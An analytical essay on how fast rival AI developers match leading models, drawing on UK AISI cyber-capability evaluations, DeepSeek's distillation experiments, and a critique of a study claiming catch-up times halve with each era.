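In May, Mythos Preview moved ahead again. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 runs. The 6-to-3 result is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good models with nine successes between them in 20 runs would split them at least that unevenly about 37% of the time by chance.

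GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored near the maximum on UK AISI's shorter tasks, so those tasks couldn't show which model was more capable. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after UK AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. So GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on these tests, but perhaps not the May version.

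Chinese models took longer. By July, Kimi K3 was generally ahead of GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own benchmarks, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability that month, it was still well behind the best American models. So a model can match its rivals on its developer's general benchmarks and still trail them in hacking, the ability Mythos Preview was known for.

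Limited access leaves other dates uncertain. Mythos Preview has no public ECI score, so there is no reliable date for when a rival matched its general capability. The 16 days between its announcement and GPT-5.5's release are weak evidence of which company had such a model first. Cloutier and colleagues consider the possibility that Mythos finished training in mid-February, about 67 days before GPT-5.5 came out. But OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, so OpenAI's true lag could be longer or shorter than 16 days, or it could even have been ahead.

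Most people could not use the full hacking ability of either model. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and gave only vetted defenders a less restricted version. Neither announcement indicated when anyone would offer that ability without such limits, which was what mattered for the public.

### What made catching up faster

Anthropic and OpenAI were probably working towards similar models at the same time. Z.ai's GLM-5 likewise appeared within a week of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Release dates this close are poor evidence of copying, and Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* notes that there is no suggestion GLM-5 borrowed from Opus.

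DeepSeek had also done much of the groundwork before o1. It published its method of comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more time to reason. OpenAI's contribution with o1 was to prove that the approach worked on a large scale.

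That knowledge can save a follower a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. A company that knows which direction works can skip some of those experiments, but nobody has measured how many. DeepSeek still spent time on two methods that failed.

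Once DeepSeek had a good base model, the remaining training for R1 was quick and cheap. The two main reinforcement learning runs took 278 hours, or less than 12 days, on 512 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, these runs and the preparation of training examples cost $294,000. The full cost of developing R1 was higher, because this figure leaves out the base model, failed experiments and salaries. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that followers adapt faster when advances come after the initial training, because they don't have to train a new model from scratch. The low cost and short duration of R1's later training support this explanation.

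Falling training costs explain less of why R1 followed o1-preview so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that new techniques and better data make a model of a given ability about three times cheaper to develop each year. Over the 130 days between the two models, that would reduce the cost by about a third. DeepSeek's own techniques mattered more. It built R1 on V3, which was the best open-weight model of its kind and had used about a tenth of the computing power of Llama 3, the next best. DeepSeek also published those techniques, so later rivals could start from them.

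Researchers who change employers can carry unpublished knowledge with them. Some left Meta to found Mistral, which released one of the strongest open-weight models of 2023. The revised R1 paper marks at least five contributors as having left DeepSeek but doesn't list where they went. These cases don't show how many months a rival gains when researchers move.

### Distillation

The best evidence on distillation comes from DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1:

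| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

Distillation worked much better than reinforcement learning at this size, although the small model scored below its teacher, R1, on every test. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing models would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The experiment probably overstates what a rival could gain from o1, because the small model learned from R1's full reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed only summaries of o1's reasoning.

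American companies have accused rivals of using this method on their models. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI alleged in a memo to US lawmakers that DeepSeek trained its systems on the outputs of American models. Google has complained of an actor that allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to discover how it reasons.

DeepSeek gives a different account in the revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper. It says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of that training. Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says the reasoning examples for the later stages came from its own models. Outsiders can't verify this account without the training data, and OpenAI's allegation doesn't establish how much any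 distillation helped.

Even when distillation seems likely, it may not be the main reason a model is strong. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled" and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. But he attributed many of its gains to its size. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model at the time.

### Three eras and a halving

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. They report that this time halved with each era. The first interval and the last column below are calculated from release dates and from their figures for the average time between leading releases.

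| Era | First closed model | Open-weight match | Catch-up time | Average time between leading releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

Followers caught up in far fewer months in the latest era than in the first, but the leaders were also releasing models about four times as often. The catch-up time didn't fall when measured in leading releases instead of months.

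The halving also depends on how Cloutier and colleagues chose and weighted benchmarks. They picked a different set for each era, partly by taste and popularity, and weighted every benchmark equally. They argue that separate sets are better than one continuous scale because benchmarks saturate, but this means a point in one era isn't comparable with a point in another.

The choice of models matters even more. Mistral claimed in December 2023 that its Mixtral 8x7B matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most tests. If that counts as the first match, the lead in the early scaling era lasted about nine months, hardly longer than in the reasoning era. If the original R1 counts as a match for o1, as it did on DeepSeek's mathematics and programming tests, the lead in the reasoning era lasted 4.3 months, and the lead in the agentic era was slightly longer.

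Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. Open-weight models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Starting the era with GPT-5.2 would turn the last halving into a fall of about 30%. Three eras are too few to tell a steady law from a run of favourable choices.

They also acknowledge that their scores are an imperfect guide to real work. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Fable for daily use.

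### What could make leads last

DeepSeek matched o1 when the method was new and a small training run was enough. According to Epoch AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected in early 2025 that the rapid growth in reinforcement learning would reach the limits of their computing capacity within one or two years. A company that follows later has to pay for a much larger run, even if it knows exactly how to do it.

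Access to chips therefore becomes more important as a method matures. That is one reason export controls could leave Chinese models further behind, as Ahmed warned. Suppose a chip shortage lengthened the time between a follower's major releases from six months to a year. Its lag grows every day until its next release, so its average lag would rise by three months, even if each new model were no further behind on release day than before.

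Keeping a model private also protects a lead, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic has continued to limit its strongest hacking models. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists restrictions on Mythos 5 and 5.1, and a period when the company needed the US government's approval to restore access to Mythos 5. But GPT-5.5 shows that secrecy gives little protection against a rival with enough researchers and computing power to make the same advance itself. For models on public sale, hiding the chain of thought makes distillation less effective, but Longpre doubts that companies can prevent distillation altogether.

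A lead might also sustain itself if a company uses a strong unreleased model to speed up research on the next one before its rivals have comparable help. Computing power may limit the gain, because researchers still need chips to test ideas even if AI writes the code faster. Experiments already took up most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024. Faster progress by the leaders wouldn't show that AI was speeding up their research, since it could also come from larger training runs or better methods.

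### Fewer months, larger gaps

A follower's lag in months can stay the same even as research speeds up. If each company's rate of progress depends only on how capable its own model is, a follower four months behind will reach each level four months after the leader and then get the same boost to its research. The lag then stays at four months while the difference in ability grows. The lag lengthens only if the follower faces an obstacle that the leader didn't, such as a shortage of chips, and shortens if the follower can copy or buy what the leader had to discover.

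When progress is faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. A four-month lag equals 4 points on a scale if leaders gain 12 points a year, and 8 points if they gain 24. Mowshowitz made this argument ("the months are denser now") about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models.

UK AISI's estimates give an example that doesn't depend on index points. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. A leader six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its follower can at the slower pace, and 2.4 times as long at the faster one. To keep the ratio at 1.7 at the faster pace, the follower would have to cut its lag to three and a half months.
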